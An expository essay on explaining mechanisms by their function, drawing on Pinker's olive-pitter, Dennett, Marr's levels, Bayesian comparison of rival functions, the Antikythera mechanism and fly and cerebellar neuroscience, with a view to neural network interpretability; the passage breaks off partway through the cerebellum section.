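# Explaining a mechanism by what it is for: functional inference in neuroscience and neural network interpretability

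## What does it mean to explain a mechanism by what it is for?

A functional explanation accounts for a system, or a part of one, by what it is for or what it contributes. For example, veins have valves to stop blood from running backwards. People explain tools and machines this way every day, and biologists and neuroscientists do the same with organs and brain circuits. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a trained neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work, have tried functional explanation too. Artificial networks are an odd case because nobody designed them part by part.

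### The olive-pitter

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker illustrated the idea in *How the Mind Works* (1997) with an object from an antique shop (reprinted in Stewart-Williams, *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*). A shopper picks up a contraption that makes no sense until it turns out to be an olive-pitter. The shopper then sees that the metal ring holds the olive, and that the lever drives an X-shaped blade through one end so that the pit comes out at the other. The springs and hinges make sense too, "in a satisfying rush of insight". The shopper also learns why canned olives have an X-shaped cut at one end.

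Without knowing the purpose, the shopper could have measured the ring, traced the full travel of the lever, and drawn the whole thing to scale. The purpose explains why the ring has roughly that diameter and shows which features matter. It also gives a standard of success. A bent blade now counts as a fault because it leaves pits in, but a scratch on the handle doesn't.

The rush of insight is weak evidence that the answer is right, since a wrong guess can feel just as good. The cut in the canned olives is better evidence, because it is a fact about something outside the device and nobody proposed the olive hypothesis to explain it.

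Pinker has told the story in several versions. In *Against Nature*, his article for *Discover* magazine, a shopper asks what a cherry pitter is and is told. The article adds that reverse engineering works "only when you have an inkling" of what the device should accomplish. Someone who took the pitter for a paperweight or a wrist exerciser could not work out what its hinges were for. McGill News (1998) reported a lecture in Montreal at which Pinker held up a real olive-pitter that his mother had found in an antique shop in Florida. In this version, nobody says what the object is. Pinker told the audience that you notice the rings and the lever and guess that the thing takes seeds out of something. You try cherries, which turn out to be too small, and then you try olives.

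In the *Discover* telling, the shopper is given the function and uses it to understand the parts, while the shopper in the Montreal telling works out the function from the parts, with a bowl of fruit as a clue.

In the interview *Organs Of Computation*, Pinker (1997) argued that anyone who finds a contraption of many finely meshing parts will assume that somebody put it together for a purpose. He thought psychologists should approach the mind the same way, although natural selection, not a designer, assembled it. His *Discover* article cites William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician who deduced that the valves in veins are there to make the blood circulate. It also cites the outer ear, whose folds filter sound differently depending on its direction, so the brain can distinguish sounds from above, below, in front and behind.

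The article also gives an example of how assuming the wrong purpose can make a working part look senseless. A honeybee's stinger has barbs, which pull the bee's body apart when the stinger comes loose. Pinker writes that through the 1950s, many biologists puzzled over body parts like this one that did their owners no good. He attributes the puzzle to the assumption that a body exists to benefit itself. The barbs make sense if the beneficiary is the genes, because copies of them are safe in the queen when the worker dies repelling an invader. So an inkling of what a part is for has to be roughly right to help explain it.

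### Three things people mean by reverse engineering

Pinker calls this kind of reasoning reverse engineering, by which he means working out what a machine was designed to do, as opposed to forward engineering, which is designing a machine to do something. Other people use the phrase differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Miłkowski finds three separate claims behind the slogan that cognitive science is reverse engineering.

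The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "reverse engineering" for inferring function from structure. *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (Dennett, 1994) defines it as interpreting an existing artifact by analysing "the design considerations that must have governed its creation" (quoted in Miłkowski). Dennett's example, reproduced in Hunt's commentary *Dennett* (2001), is a electronic widget made by General Electric that Raytheon wants to compete with. Raytheon's engineers buy several of the widgets, run them, benchmark them, x-ray them and take them apart. They then ask questions that they assume have answers: why General Electric made these wires so heavy, what the extra memory registers are for, and whether that is a double layer of insulation and, if so, why anyone bothered with it.

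Dennett knew that the assumption is sometimes false. *Re: Dennett* (Clark, 2001), another commentary, quotes a passage in which he grants that engineers put pointless things in their designs, forget to remove parts that no longer do anything and overlook shortcuts. He still holds that "optimality must be the default assumption", because an analyst who cannot presume a good rationale for what she sees has no way to begin. The assumption lets her start but does not guarantee what she will find, and much of the dispute over functional explanation is about people who forget to drop it when the evidence goes against it.

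**Taking a system apart.** Software engineers have a definition of reverse engineering that leaves out purpose. Miłkowski reports that Chikofsky and Cross, writing in *IEEE Software* in 1990, defined it as identifying a system's components and their relations, and representing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. An exploded drawing of the olive-pitter would qualify even if it never mentioned olives. Miłkowski objects that the definition covers nearly every science of complex systems, so calling cognitive science reverse engineering in this sense is close to trivial. He has a point about the slogan, but taking things apart is still hard work, and one can do it without learning what anything is for.

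An analyst can also make a working copy of a mechanism, often in a different medium, which engineers call reengineering. Miłkowski's example is the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 broke human problem solving down into single operations, matched these to what people said aloud and where their eyes moved, and wrote the operations as a computer program. They then compared the program's run with the human records. Rebuilding a mechanism exposes gaps that an analyst can miss in a diagram. Miłkowski cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that if you can't make a thing, you don't know how it works. Miłkowski treats this only as a negative test, since building a thing successfully doesn't guarantee that you understand it.

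A copy that reproduces a mechanism's results may work differently, so its success can mislead. Miłkowski adopts Jerry Fodor's distinction between weakly equivalent simulations, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent ones, which also get there by the same causal process. Only strong equivalence explains the original. A cook can remove the pits from olives with a paring knife, but watching the cook wouldn't explain how an olive pitter's lever works. How much has to match depends on what one wants explained. The IBM 7090 was a transistor version of the IBM 709, which ran on vacuum tubes, and any program ran equivalently on either machine. The two have the same organisation if one wants to explain how they execute software, but not if one wants to explain why one is faster or why they break down in different ways.

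In practice, people who reverse-engineer a brain circuit or a trained network both take it apart and infer what it is for. They try to identify its parts, the roles of those parts, and the design considerations behind them. When they succeed, it helps to ask which of these three they have identified.

### Two things people mean by function

The word "function" is also ambiguous, and philosophers usually illustrate this with the heart. A heart pumps blood and, just as reliably, makes a thumping sound. The sound is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but hardly anyone would say that the heart is for making it.

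One account of function is historical. Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) proposes that the function of X is Z when Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, since animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped. Its thumping meets only the first. Ruth Millikan developed a historical account in much greater detail in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her view, an item's function is, roughly, what earlier items of its kind did that explains why there came to be more of them. A selected function is the effect for which design, natural selection or training kept a part. In Elliott Sober's terms, which Dennett borrows in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), there was selection *of* hearts that thump, but selection *for* pumping.

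The historical account explains well how a part can have a function it fails to perform. A malformed heart that has never moved any blood is still for pumping, which is why we call it defective. But on this account, a claim about function depends on the past, which may be hard to establish.

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins defined function without reference to a part's history. He explained a capacity of a whole system by the simpler capacities of its parts. A part's function, or causal role, is whatever it contributes to that explanation. The heart functions as a pump relative to the body's capacity to move oxygen, nutrients and wastes around. Cummins thought that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong mainly because everybody tacitly assumes that circulation is the capacity being explained. The sound does have a causal role relative to other capacities, such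 as the body's capacity to give a listening doctor evidence about its valves.

An experimenter can test a causal role today. Stopping the heart stops circulation, but muffling its sound does not. Neuroscientists apply the same logic when they make a lesion, as do interpretability researchers when they perform an ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a network to see what changes. But causal roles are too easy to assign, because every part contributes to some capacity if the analyst is free to choose the capacity. Without a history, it is also harder to say what the part *ought* to be doing.

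The two kinds of function coincide in the olive-pitter, but they can differ in other household objects. Dennett mentions old-fashioned sad-irons, which people once used to press clothes and now buy as bookends and doorstops. Pressing clothes explains why the iron has a flat base and a handle, but not why it is on a bookshelf. Dennett concludes that the inventor of an artifact is just another user, with some privileged knowledge but no final say over what it is for. Wright's definition does not settle the matter in the inventor's favor either, since the iron is now on the shelf *because* it holds up books. A selected function can be replaced, and a part may have an old one and a new one at the same time. When two people disagree about what something is for, one may be talking about how it got there and the other about what it does now.

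### Marr's levels and the design stance

The vision scientist David Marr gave neuroscience its standard way of organizing these questions. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that a full understanding of an information-processing system must explain what problem the system solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels, and introduced them using the example of a cash register.

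What a cash register does is add. Marr then asks why it should add and not, say, multiply, and he finds the answer in what shoppers regard as a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the till should make no difference, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. Written as arithmetic, the rules are:

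- a + 0 = a
- a + b = b + a
- (a + b) + c = a + (b + c)
- a + (−a) = 0

Strictly, these rules don't single out addition, although Marr took them to. A cash register that cubed the prices, summed the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four, and would charge about 1.26 for two items costing 1 each. Adding the obvious rule that two of the same item cost twice as much as one would exclude that register. Even for a cash register, it takes some care to state the problem precisely enough that only one function satisfies it.

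Machines that add can use different procedures. A register might hold numbers in decimal notation, add the rightmost digits and carry, or it might use binary notation and other steps. The same procedure can also run on different physical parts. An old mechanical till uses toothed wheels, a new one uses transistors, and a child who adds the same column by the same right-to-left rule uses neurons. Knowing that a machine adds therefore narrows down its procedure without determining it, and knowing the procedure narrows down the hardware in the same way. According to Dennett's summary of Marr, which Clark quotes, the maximum speed of the machinery also rules out some procedures that would otherwise work.

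Marr recommended starting with the problem a system solves. On Dennett's account of Marr's view, a modeller who starts with single neurons and builds up through cell assemblies to whole systems will get lost in the detail and never understand the whole. Dennett also reports an early objection from V. S. Ramachandran and others that Marr's approach presupposes that someone can specify what vision is for and that the machinery does it optimally. Both assumptions are harmless for a cash register, which is made to a shopkeeper's order, but they are less safe for the visual system, which nobody ordered.

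The design stance is Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it works as it was designed to. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven can predict that it will sound at seven without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the exact state of the material, and with the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The design stance saves a lot of work, but its predictions fail when the clock is broken, and the owner then has to look at the parts. It also starts from a known function and predicts behaviour, whereas a reverse engineer starts from the behaviour and the parts and has to infer the function.

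Both directions of reasoning are easier when people have engineered the mechanism. In a passage that Hunt quotes, Dennett observes that engineers worry about unforeseen side effects, so they isolate subsystems from one another and give each a single, well-defined job. Natural selection has no foresight and does not systematically separate functions this way, and its products often contain parts with several functions. An olive-pitter has one ring, which holds the olive, because its maker designed it that way, but other mechanisms may not divide their functions so neatly.

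### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Engineers stack units in layers, each feeding the next. Most current language models also contain attention heads, which calculate, for each position in a text, how much information to bring over from other positions. A large model has many billions of weights.

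The weights usually start out random. Training then adjusts them to improve a chosen quantity, the training objective, which for a language model is typically accuracy in predicting the next word. The training program measures the error on a batch of examples and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower it. Then it moves each weight a little in the helpful direction:

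new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it an enormous number of times.

People choose a neural network's objective, training data and architecture, meaning the number of layers and heads and how they connect. Training then determines what each unit or head does, so there is no blueprint that lists their functions.

A researcher with such a network is in some ways much better off than the shopper in the antique shop. She can read every weight exactly, rerun the machine as often as she likes and silence any part of it. She even knows what quantity the training improved, but she has no statement of what the parts are for. Readers can draw two different hopes from the olive-pitter example. One, from the *Discover* telling, is that the springs and levers will make sense once somebody supplies the right purpose. The other, from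 the lecture in Montreal, is that we can infer the purpose from the parts by examining the rings and the lever and trying the device on some fruit. Either could be true of a brain or a network while the other is false.

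## How can a function be inferred when nobody can say what the device is for?

Someone who finds a strange device and has nobody to ask must guess what it is for and then test the guess. She works out which parts a device would need to perform that function and compares them with the parts in front of her. The device may lack some of the parts it would need, or have parts that would be of no use if her guess were right. A good guess should also let her predict something about a part she hasn't examined yet, so she examines that part to check. Then she does the same for other functions, because one of them may fit the device better.

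### Comparing rival functions

Probability theory has a rule for this comparison, the odds form of Bayes' theorem. If S is the structure she finds, and F1 and F2 are two possible functions, then

P(F1|S) / P(F2|S) = [P(S|F1) / P(S|F2)] × [P(F1) / P(F2)]

The last ratio is the odds between the two functions before she looks at the structure. P(S|F1) is the probability that a device would have this structure if F1 were its function, so the middle ratio measures how much better F1 predicts the structure than F2 does. If both predict it equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if both predict it very well.

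We can work through the olive-pitter example with made-up numbers. The shopper sees a ring, a lever and an X-shaped blade, and thinks of two possible functions, pitting olives and punching holes in leather. One olive-pitter in five has parts like these, but only one leather punch in a hundred does, which favours olives by 20 to 1. Antique shops stock four leather punches for every olive-pitter, so the odds drop to 5 to 1. She predicts that a pitter would have an opening under the ring for the pit to fall through, while a punch would have something solid for the blade to strike. She turns the device over and finds an opening. If nine in ten pitters with these parts have an opening, and one in ten such punches do, the odds rise to 45 to 1. If she considers only these two functions, she should be about 98 percent sure that the device pits olives.

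But she forgot about cherries. Suppose that cherry-pitters are three times as common as olive-pitters and just as likely to have all these parts.

| Function | Relative number in shops | Share with ring, lever and blade | Share of those with an opening | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pits olives | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Punches leather | 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Pits cherries | 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.540 |

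The products add up to 0.724, and olives account for 0.180, or 25 percent of the total. Her arithmetic was correct, but her list left out cherries, the most likely answer. To tell an olive-pitter from a cherry-pitter, she needs a feature on which they differ, such as the width of the ring. If 60 percent of olive-pitters have a ring this wide but only 5 percent of cherry-pitters do, the odds change from 3 to 1 in favor of cherries to 4 to 1 in favor of olives.

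The formula compares only the functions that somebody has thought of, so it can't show that the list is incomplete. Often the best sign of a missing function is a part of the device that none of the listed functions requires.

### What Price took the Antikythera mechanism to be

Archaeologists faced this problem with a bronze device that sponge divers recovered in 1901 from an ancient shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. It is now in 82 fragments containing 30 gears, and no other machine of its kind survives from antiquity. *Like Opening a Pyramid and Finding an Atomic Bomb* (Jones, 2018) recounts the early guesses. Periklis Rediadis, a Greek naval officer, argued in 1903 that it was a kind of astrolabe. The philologist Albert Rehm thought it was a planetarium, a machine that imitates the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets.

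The historian of science Derek de Solla Price examined the fragments in Athens in 1958. He listed four kinds of evidence for the device's purpose: the gears, the dials, the inscriptions and any similar machines. He thought researchers had to use all four because none was complete. He worked out where the three main fragments had sat, which gave him a layout close to the one most researchers accept today. The user turned a crank or knob, gears passed the motion on at different rates, and pointers on the front and back showed the state of the heavens.

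Price called the device "a calendar computer", according to *Gears from the Greeks*, the American Philosophical Society's page about his 1974 monograph. He thought it contained a differential, a gear arrangement that can subtract one rotation from another. Subtracting the Sun's motion from the Moon's would give the Moon's phase. His general idea was sound, but much of the detail was wrong. Jones reports that all of Price's early tooth counts were incorrect, some by as much as 25 percent, and that he mistook the spiral dials on the back for sets of concentric rings. Price also found a slot in one of the gears and attributed it to an ancient repair. The guess was reasonable, but almost any odd feature of an old machine could be a repair, and the repair explanation didn't predict which gear would have the slot or what shape it would be.

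### Eclipses and the uneven Moon

In *Decoding an Ancient Computer* (Scientific American, 2009), the mathematician and filmmaker Tony Freeth described how he and his collaborators arrived at a better answer. New X-ray scans showed them the gears layer by layer. Freeth estimated from the surviving pieces of the lower back dial that its spiral scale had between 220 and 225 divisions. He thought at once of 223, because Babylonian astronomers had known that a similar eclipse usually occurs 223 lunar months after an earlier one, an interval called the Saros cycle.

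If the dial predicted eclipses, its marks should follow the pattern of eclipses. Freeth found groups of symbols between the divisions, nearly all containing the first letter of the Greek word for Moon or Sun, or both letters. The groups were five or six months apart, matching the intervals between possible eclipses.

The function also constrains the gears. The spiral has four turns, so its pointer must go round four times in 223 months. A gear train's ratio is a product of fractions made of tooth counts, and 223 is prime, so some gear must have 223 teeth or a multiple of 223. The radiologist Charalambos Karakalos had estimated that the largest gear at the back had 222 teeth. Michael Wright, a curator at the Science Museum in London, had revised that to 223, and the astronomer Mike Edmunds confirmed it. *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*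 (Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues, 2006) reports that this gear had no use in earlier models. The paper's own model needed one more gear, now lost, to drive it, and the scans show a broken shaft where that gear would have been.

The large gear also carried two small gears that meshed with two others, and all four seemed to have 50 teeth. Meshed gears with the same number of teeth turn at the same rate, so the arrangement seemed to serve no purpose. However, Wright had noticed that one of the gears has a pin that slides in a slot in its neighbour, and that the two turn on slightly different axes. He had considered whether this modelled the Moon's motion and rejected the idea.

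Freeth and colleagues revived the idea. They estimated that the axes are about 1.1 mm apart and that the pin sits 9.6 mm from the centre of its gear. As the first gear turns steadily, the pin moves nearer to the second gear's axis and then farther from it. The second gear runs fast when the pin is near, because the same movement sweeps out a wider angle, and slow when the pin is far away. The two gears complete their turns together, but in between, the second gets up to 6.5 degrees ahead or behind. The Moon speeds up and slows down in a similar way as it crosses the sky, and the Greek astronomer Hipparchos had a theory of this in the second century BC. His figures imply 5.9 or 4.5 degrees, so the match is only rough. Freeth and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of locating the axes in a scan.

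The tooth counts give stronger evidence. The point at which the Moon moves fastest itself drifts round the sky about once in nine years, so a good model needs something that turns at that rate. The astronomical cycles already built into the machine fix how fast. In 19 years there are 235 lunar months, and the Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times. In 223 lunar months it returns to its fastest point 239 times. The drift, in turns per year, is therefore

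254/19 − (235/19 × 239/223) = 477/4237 ≈ 0.1126

Since 477 is 9 × 53, and 53 is prime, this rate calls for a gear with 53 teeth. Freeth reached the same number by trial and error. A gear with 26 teeth was slightly wrong in one direction and a gear with 27 in the other, so he tried 26½, even though a gear can't have half a tooth. It matched to nine decimal places, and he realised that twice 26½ is 53, which was Wright's estimate for a crucial gear. Two gears with 53 teeth cancel each other out on the way to the eclipse dial, so they don't help predict eclipses, but they do help move the Moon correctly. If the slot were a repair, the 53 teeth and the off-centre axes would have to be separate coincidences.

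The same research also produced a real case of the forgotten cherry-pitter. One of the small back dials is divided into four quadrants. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues took it for a 76-year calendar dial, which would need four quadrants because the cycle consists of four 19-year cycles. Freeth later read the word "NEMEA" beside one of the quadrants, and the dial turned out to show a four-year cycle of athletic games, including the Olympics. Four quadrants suit that function just as well, but nobody had considered it.

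### How many days were on the calendar ring?

The function of the front dial is harder to infer. It has a movable ring marked with Egyptian month names, above a circle of small holes that could take a locking pin. The Egyptian year had 365 days and no leap years, so moving the ring by one hole every four years would have kept it aligned with the solar year. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues found that the spacing of the holes fit a full circle of 365, with a possible range of 363 to 365. In 2020 Chris Budiselic and colleagues used new X-ray measurements to argue for 354 holes, one for each day in a year of twelve lunar months.

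Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, reanalysed the same measurements. Less than a quarter of the ring survives, in pieces that have shifted slightly. Woan and Bayley assumed that the maker had spaced the holes evenly round a circle, with small random errors. They estimated the number of holes, the radius of the circle, the size of the errors and the position of each piece, 22 unknown quantities in all. They also let the errors along the circle differ in size from those across it, and found errors of about 0.13 mm along it and 0.03 mm across it. Treating the errors as equal would have made the hole count about three times less certain.

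They estimated 355.2 holes, give or take 1.4. When they left out the holes next to breaks and the shortest pieces, the estimate fell to 354.1. On the full data, 354 holes are about 229 times as probable as 360, the number needed for twelve 30-day months. The same formula gives odds of roughly 30 billion to 1 against 365 holes.

That last number holds only if the model is right, and the holes may not be evenly spaced, or the ring may have a crack that the model leaves out. If there is one chance in a thousand of a mistake large enough to make 365 holes look like 355, the odds against 365 are nearer a thousand to one. Removing the most suspect holes moved the estimate further from 365, so damage near the known breaks is unlikely to explain the gap.

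The hole count alone doesn't establish the function. On the full data, 355 is the most probable whole number, and 356 is more probable than 354. A lunar year has 354 days, or occasionally 355, but nobody has proposed a use for 356, so it was left out of the comparison. Woan and Bayley also started by treating every number of holes as equally likely, which a historian who can read the Egyptian month names might not do.

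Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, finds no fault in Budiselic's analysis but struggles to make sense of the result. The machine's other gearing shows a good knowledge of the year's true length, so a 354-day year on the main display would be odd. He mentions that the ring could have belonged to a different instrument on the same ship, but provisionally accepts that it did not. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis (2025), in *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front Dial Parts*, keep the old count and divide the year into 365 equal parts. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism* (2024) also keeps the 365-day ring and adds a lost dial to remind the user when to move it, because its authors kept forgetting to do so with their own working models. This prediction of an unseen part is weak, since an ancient owner could have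 kept a note.

The measurements are strong evidence against 365 holes. The case for a lunar calendar is weaker, because it also depends on someone having used Egyptian month names for a lunar year, and Wright reports that Egyptologists have not clearly resolved whether anyone did.

### Could the machine have run?

Computer models of the Antikythera mechanism usually give it perfect gears. *Reconstructing the lost eclipse events of the Saros spiral* (2022) objects that this puts the device in a "sterilized and perfect mechanical world". In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) simulated imperfect gears. The device's gear teeth are triangular, unlike modern ones, so they transmit motion unevenly. When the simulated gears were flawless, this unevenness had little effect. The eclipse pointer, for example, never strayed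 by more than about half a day.

Szigety and Arenas then added the manufacturing errors that Edmunds had measured in the scans, namely unevenly spaced teeth and some off-centre gears. This version jammed in 90 percent of 30 runs. The gears that drive the eclipse dial stopped after an average of 121 days of simulated time. Because one input drives everything, a single jam stops the whole machine.

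So either the machine never worked, or its original gears were better than the ones Edmunds measured. Szigety and Arenas favour better gears. Two thousand years in the sea may have deformed the metal, the scans may not locate the tips of the teeth precisely, and many gears are incomplete. Their explanation is plausible, but it reverses the usual inference. With the odds formula, we take the structure as given and infer the function, while Szigety and Arenas rely partly on the function to argue that the measurements of the structure are wrong. If researchers explained away every misfit like this, no structure could count against a function. Corroding new bronze gears of known shape in seawater would be an independent test.

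Even if the machine ran, its dial might not have shown every effect its maker intended. In simulations with the largest errors that still let the gears turn, the Moon pointer was typically off by about 9.5 degrees, more than the 6.5 degrees that the pin and slot contribute. Edmunds had reached a similar conclusion and thought the device was more of an educational display than a precise instrument. In that case, modelling the Moon's uneven motion would be the selected function of the pin and slot, even if nobody could see the effect on the dial.

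### What the inference takes for granted

This reasoning assumes that somebody made the machine for a purpose, so a strange part probably has a reason, though perhaps not a good one. Freeth and colleagues admired the "great economy and ingenuity of design", but Wright calls part of the gearing "ingenious, but poor". He shows that the maker used six pairs of gears to drive the eclipse dial, the calendar dial and the platform for the Moon's gears, when four would have been enough. He concludes that someone altered the instrument in antiquity, in which case some parts may make sense only as remnants of an earlier version. Formal tests of optimality, discussed later, face the same difficulty.

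The researchers also needed a short list of possible purposes. Freeth could narrow "between 220 and 225" to exactly 223 because that number already had a meaning in Babylonian and Greek astronomy. Inscriptions on the machine, including one that mentions 223, then helped to check the choice. If the device had come from an unknown tradition and had no writing on it, he would have had six whole numbers to choose from and little reason to prefer one.

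Finally, functions are easier to infer if each part has its own job. The 223-tooth gear both helps drive the eclipse dial and carries the gears for the Moon. Researchers could still separate these two jobs by following each train of gears and multiplying out the tooth counts. One small gear survives alone in its own fragment, with no train to follow, and nobody has established what it did.

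## Where has a guess at function explained a part of the nervous system?

Neuroscientists have made some successful guesses about what parts of the brain are for, even though they have no maker's intentions or inscriptions to go on. Four of the best known concern how a fly's eye signals contrast, how the cerebellum learns, how animals locate sounds, and how they keep track of which way they are facing. Each guess led to predictions that experimenters could test, and some of the ideas had to be revised in light of the results.

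### A response curve that fits the fly's world

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the Cambridge physiologist Barlow (1961) compared studying the senses to examining a bird's wing without knowing that birds fly. An anatomist could describe the feathers, strong muscles and light construction and miss that they are for flight. In Barlow's view, researchers had likewise recorded from many sensory relays, where one set of neurons passes signals to the next, but had little idea what the relays accomplished.

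He considered three answers. A relay might detect a few "passwords", such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap. It might be a filter that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Or it might recode the incoming signals so that fewer nerve impulses carry nearly the same information. Barlow spent most of the paper on recoding, an idea that neuroscientists now call efficient coding. He defined the waste that a relay should reduce as

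redundancy = 1 − (information carried / most information the channel could carry)

Barlow worked through a small example in which two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others leave it. Silence in both inputs is the most common event, so it should produce silence in both outputs, which uses no impulses. If B almost never fires without A, then B firing alone is the rarest event and should produce the output that uses the most impulses, one in each fibre. The two remaining inputs, A alone and A with B, must each trigger a different one of the output fibres. One of the outputs therefore fires exactly when A and B differ. An experimenter who tested A and B separately could record from that fibre for a long time without understanding it.

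Barlow predicted that relays would respond less to usual stimuli and would change their codes when the stimuli changed, but he gave no numbers. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, turned the idea into a curve that he could measure. He studied the large monopolar cells of the fly's eye, which receive signals directly from the light receptors and respond to contrast:

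contrast = (I − I₀) / I₀

Here, I is the light intensity at one point and I₀ is the average intensity around it. A completely dark point has a contrast of −1.

These cells respond with a graded voltage instead of impulses, so they have no firing rate to reduce. Their voltage range is limited, and the next neuron can distinguish only a limited number of levels within it. Atick (1992) explains in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* that if the cell is too sensitive, strong contrasts all push it to its limit and become indistinguishable. If it is not sensitive enough, faint contrasts barely change the voltage and the ends of the range go unused.

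The best compromise uses every level equally often. A cell with N distinguishable levels, and very little noise, conveys on average

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits

per response, where pᵢ is the share of the time it spends at level i. This sum is largest when all the shares are equal. Four equally used levels convey 2 bits. If the cell spends 70 percent of its time at one level and 10 percent at each of the others, it conveys only about 1.36 bits.

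We can now derive the curve that gives equal use. Let F(c) be the fraction of natural contrasts that are no higher than c, which is called the cumulative distribution. Suppose the cell's response y, on a scale from 0 to 1, is simply F(c). For any level q, let c_q be the contrast that a fraction q of natural contrasts do not exceed. Then

P(y ≤ q) = P(F(c) ≤ q) = P(c ≤ c_q) = q

The response falls in each tenth of its range a tenth of the time. The slope of the response curve at any contrast equals that contrast's probability density, so the cell is most sensitive to differences among the most common contrasts.

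Laughlin built a photodetector to measure the contrasts a fly meets. According to *Thinking about the brain*, he matched its aperture and colour sensitivity to those of the fly's retina. He scanned dry woodland and lakeside vegetation with it and computed the cumulative distribution of the contrasts. He also recorded the cells' peak voltage when a light suddenly became brighter or dimmer than a steady background. When he plotted both on one graph, the responses lay close to the cumulative curve, although he had adjusted nothing to make them fit.

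The curve is a plain S shape, though, and many cells that saturate at both ends would produce one. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) calls Laughlin's paper inspiring but makes the same reservation. The natural contrasts predict, more specifically, that the curve should be steepest near zero contrast and rise mostly between about −0.5 and 0.5. Both predictions held, and either could easily have failed. The derivation also assumes that the noise is small and equal at every voltage, and Laughlin's analysis left out how the response changes over time.

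A harder test is to change the inputs and see whether the curve changes to match. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* describes such a test on a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. Experimenters showed the fly a random pattern moving at varying velocities and changed the spread of those velocities by a factor of ten. The same velocity could then produce responses that differed by orders of magnitude, but the curves coincided when the experimenters divided each velocity by the spread. The neuron had stretched its curve by the amount that conveyed the most information in a model of the cell. Just after a sudden change of spread, before the neuron had adjusted, each impulse conveyed less information. This is better evidence for efficient coding than a single S-shaped curve, because a cell that merely saturates would not be expected to rescale by the right amount.

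A fly also needs information about brightness. The Bernstein Network (2020) reported that fruit flies failed to respond appropriately to visual stimuli when their L3 cells were inactive. L3 belongs to the same layer as the large monopolar cells that respond to contrast, but it responds to the level of light. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* explains that L1, L2, L4 and L5 respond mostly to quick changes, while L3 adds up light over time. A light receptor's response begins with a burst that depends on contrast and continues at a level that depends on brightness. *First-order visual interneurons distribute distinct contrast and luminance information* explains that the neurons that follow take up these two components in different proportions. Barlow had anticipated something like this in 1961, when he pointed out that an animal needs the average light level to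 control its pupils, but that a redundancy-reducing code tends to remove such averages.

Efficient coding has had similar results in the retinas of vertebrates. The optic nerve is a bottleneck, because some 100 million light receptors feed about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the nerve. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, credit the theory with explaining why many ganglion cells compare the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. It also explains why some cells signal brightening and others darkening, and why the darkening cells are often smaller and more numerous. But the mouse retina has at least 32 types of ganglion cell, and the theory accounts for only some of this variety. Most of its models treat the cells as nearly linear, which is a poor approximation for natural scenes. Virgili and Marre suggest that maximising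 information works best for cells that serve many kinds of behaviour, because it roughly suits them all. A more specialised cell, such as one that mainly helps a mouse catch crickets, may discard most of the scene.

Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, objects that nobody can refute the idea that neural codes are optimal, because its defenders can always propose another goal for a code that looks wasteful. Barlow later decided that he had overemphasised compression and that redundancy is useful, and Kim criticises him for crediting natural selection with the redundancy too. The objection is a good one against the general idea, but it is much weaker against Laughlin, who specified the goal, the inputs and the limited range before he compared the curves. His prediction would have failed if the cell's response had been steepest at the wrong contrast.

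### A learning device in the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to make movements smooth and accurate. By the late 1960s, anatomists had described its very regular wiring in detail. Mossy fibres carry signals to an enormous number of tiny granule cells. These send out long, thin parallel fibres, which pass through the branches of the flat Purkinje cells. One Purkinje cell may receive around 200,000 parallel fibres but usually only one climbing fibre, which winds round its branches and excites it far more strongly than any parallel fibre.

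David Marr proposed a reason for this odd arrangement in "A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex" (1969). He suggested that the parallel fibres carry information about the present situation, and that the climbing fibre signals that the Purkinje cell should respond to it. Synapses from parallel fibres that were active when the climbing fibre fired would grow stronger. After enough practice, the parallel fibres alone would drive the cell, and the animal could perform the movement without the climbing fibre's signal.

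James Albus, an engineer at NASA, independently proposed a similar theory in "A Theory of Cerebellar Function" (1971). He compared the circuit to the perceptron, an early pattern-recognising machine that learns from its mistakes. But he concluded that the synapses must mainly weaken, because learning would otherwise be unstable.

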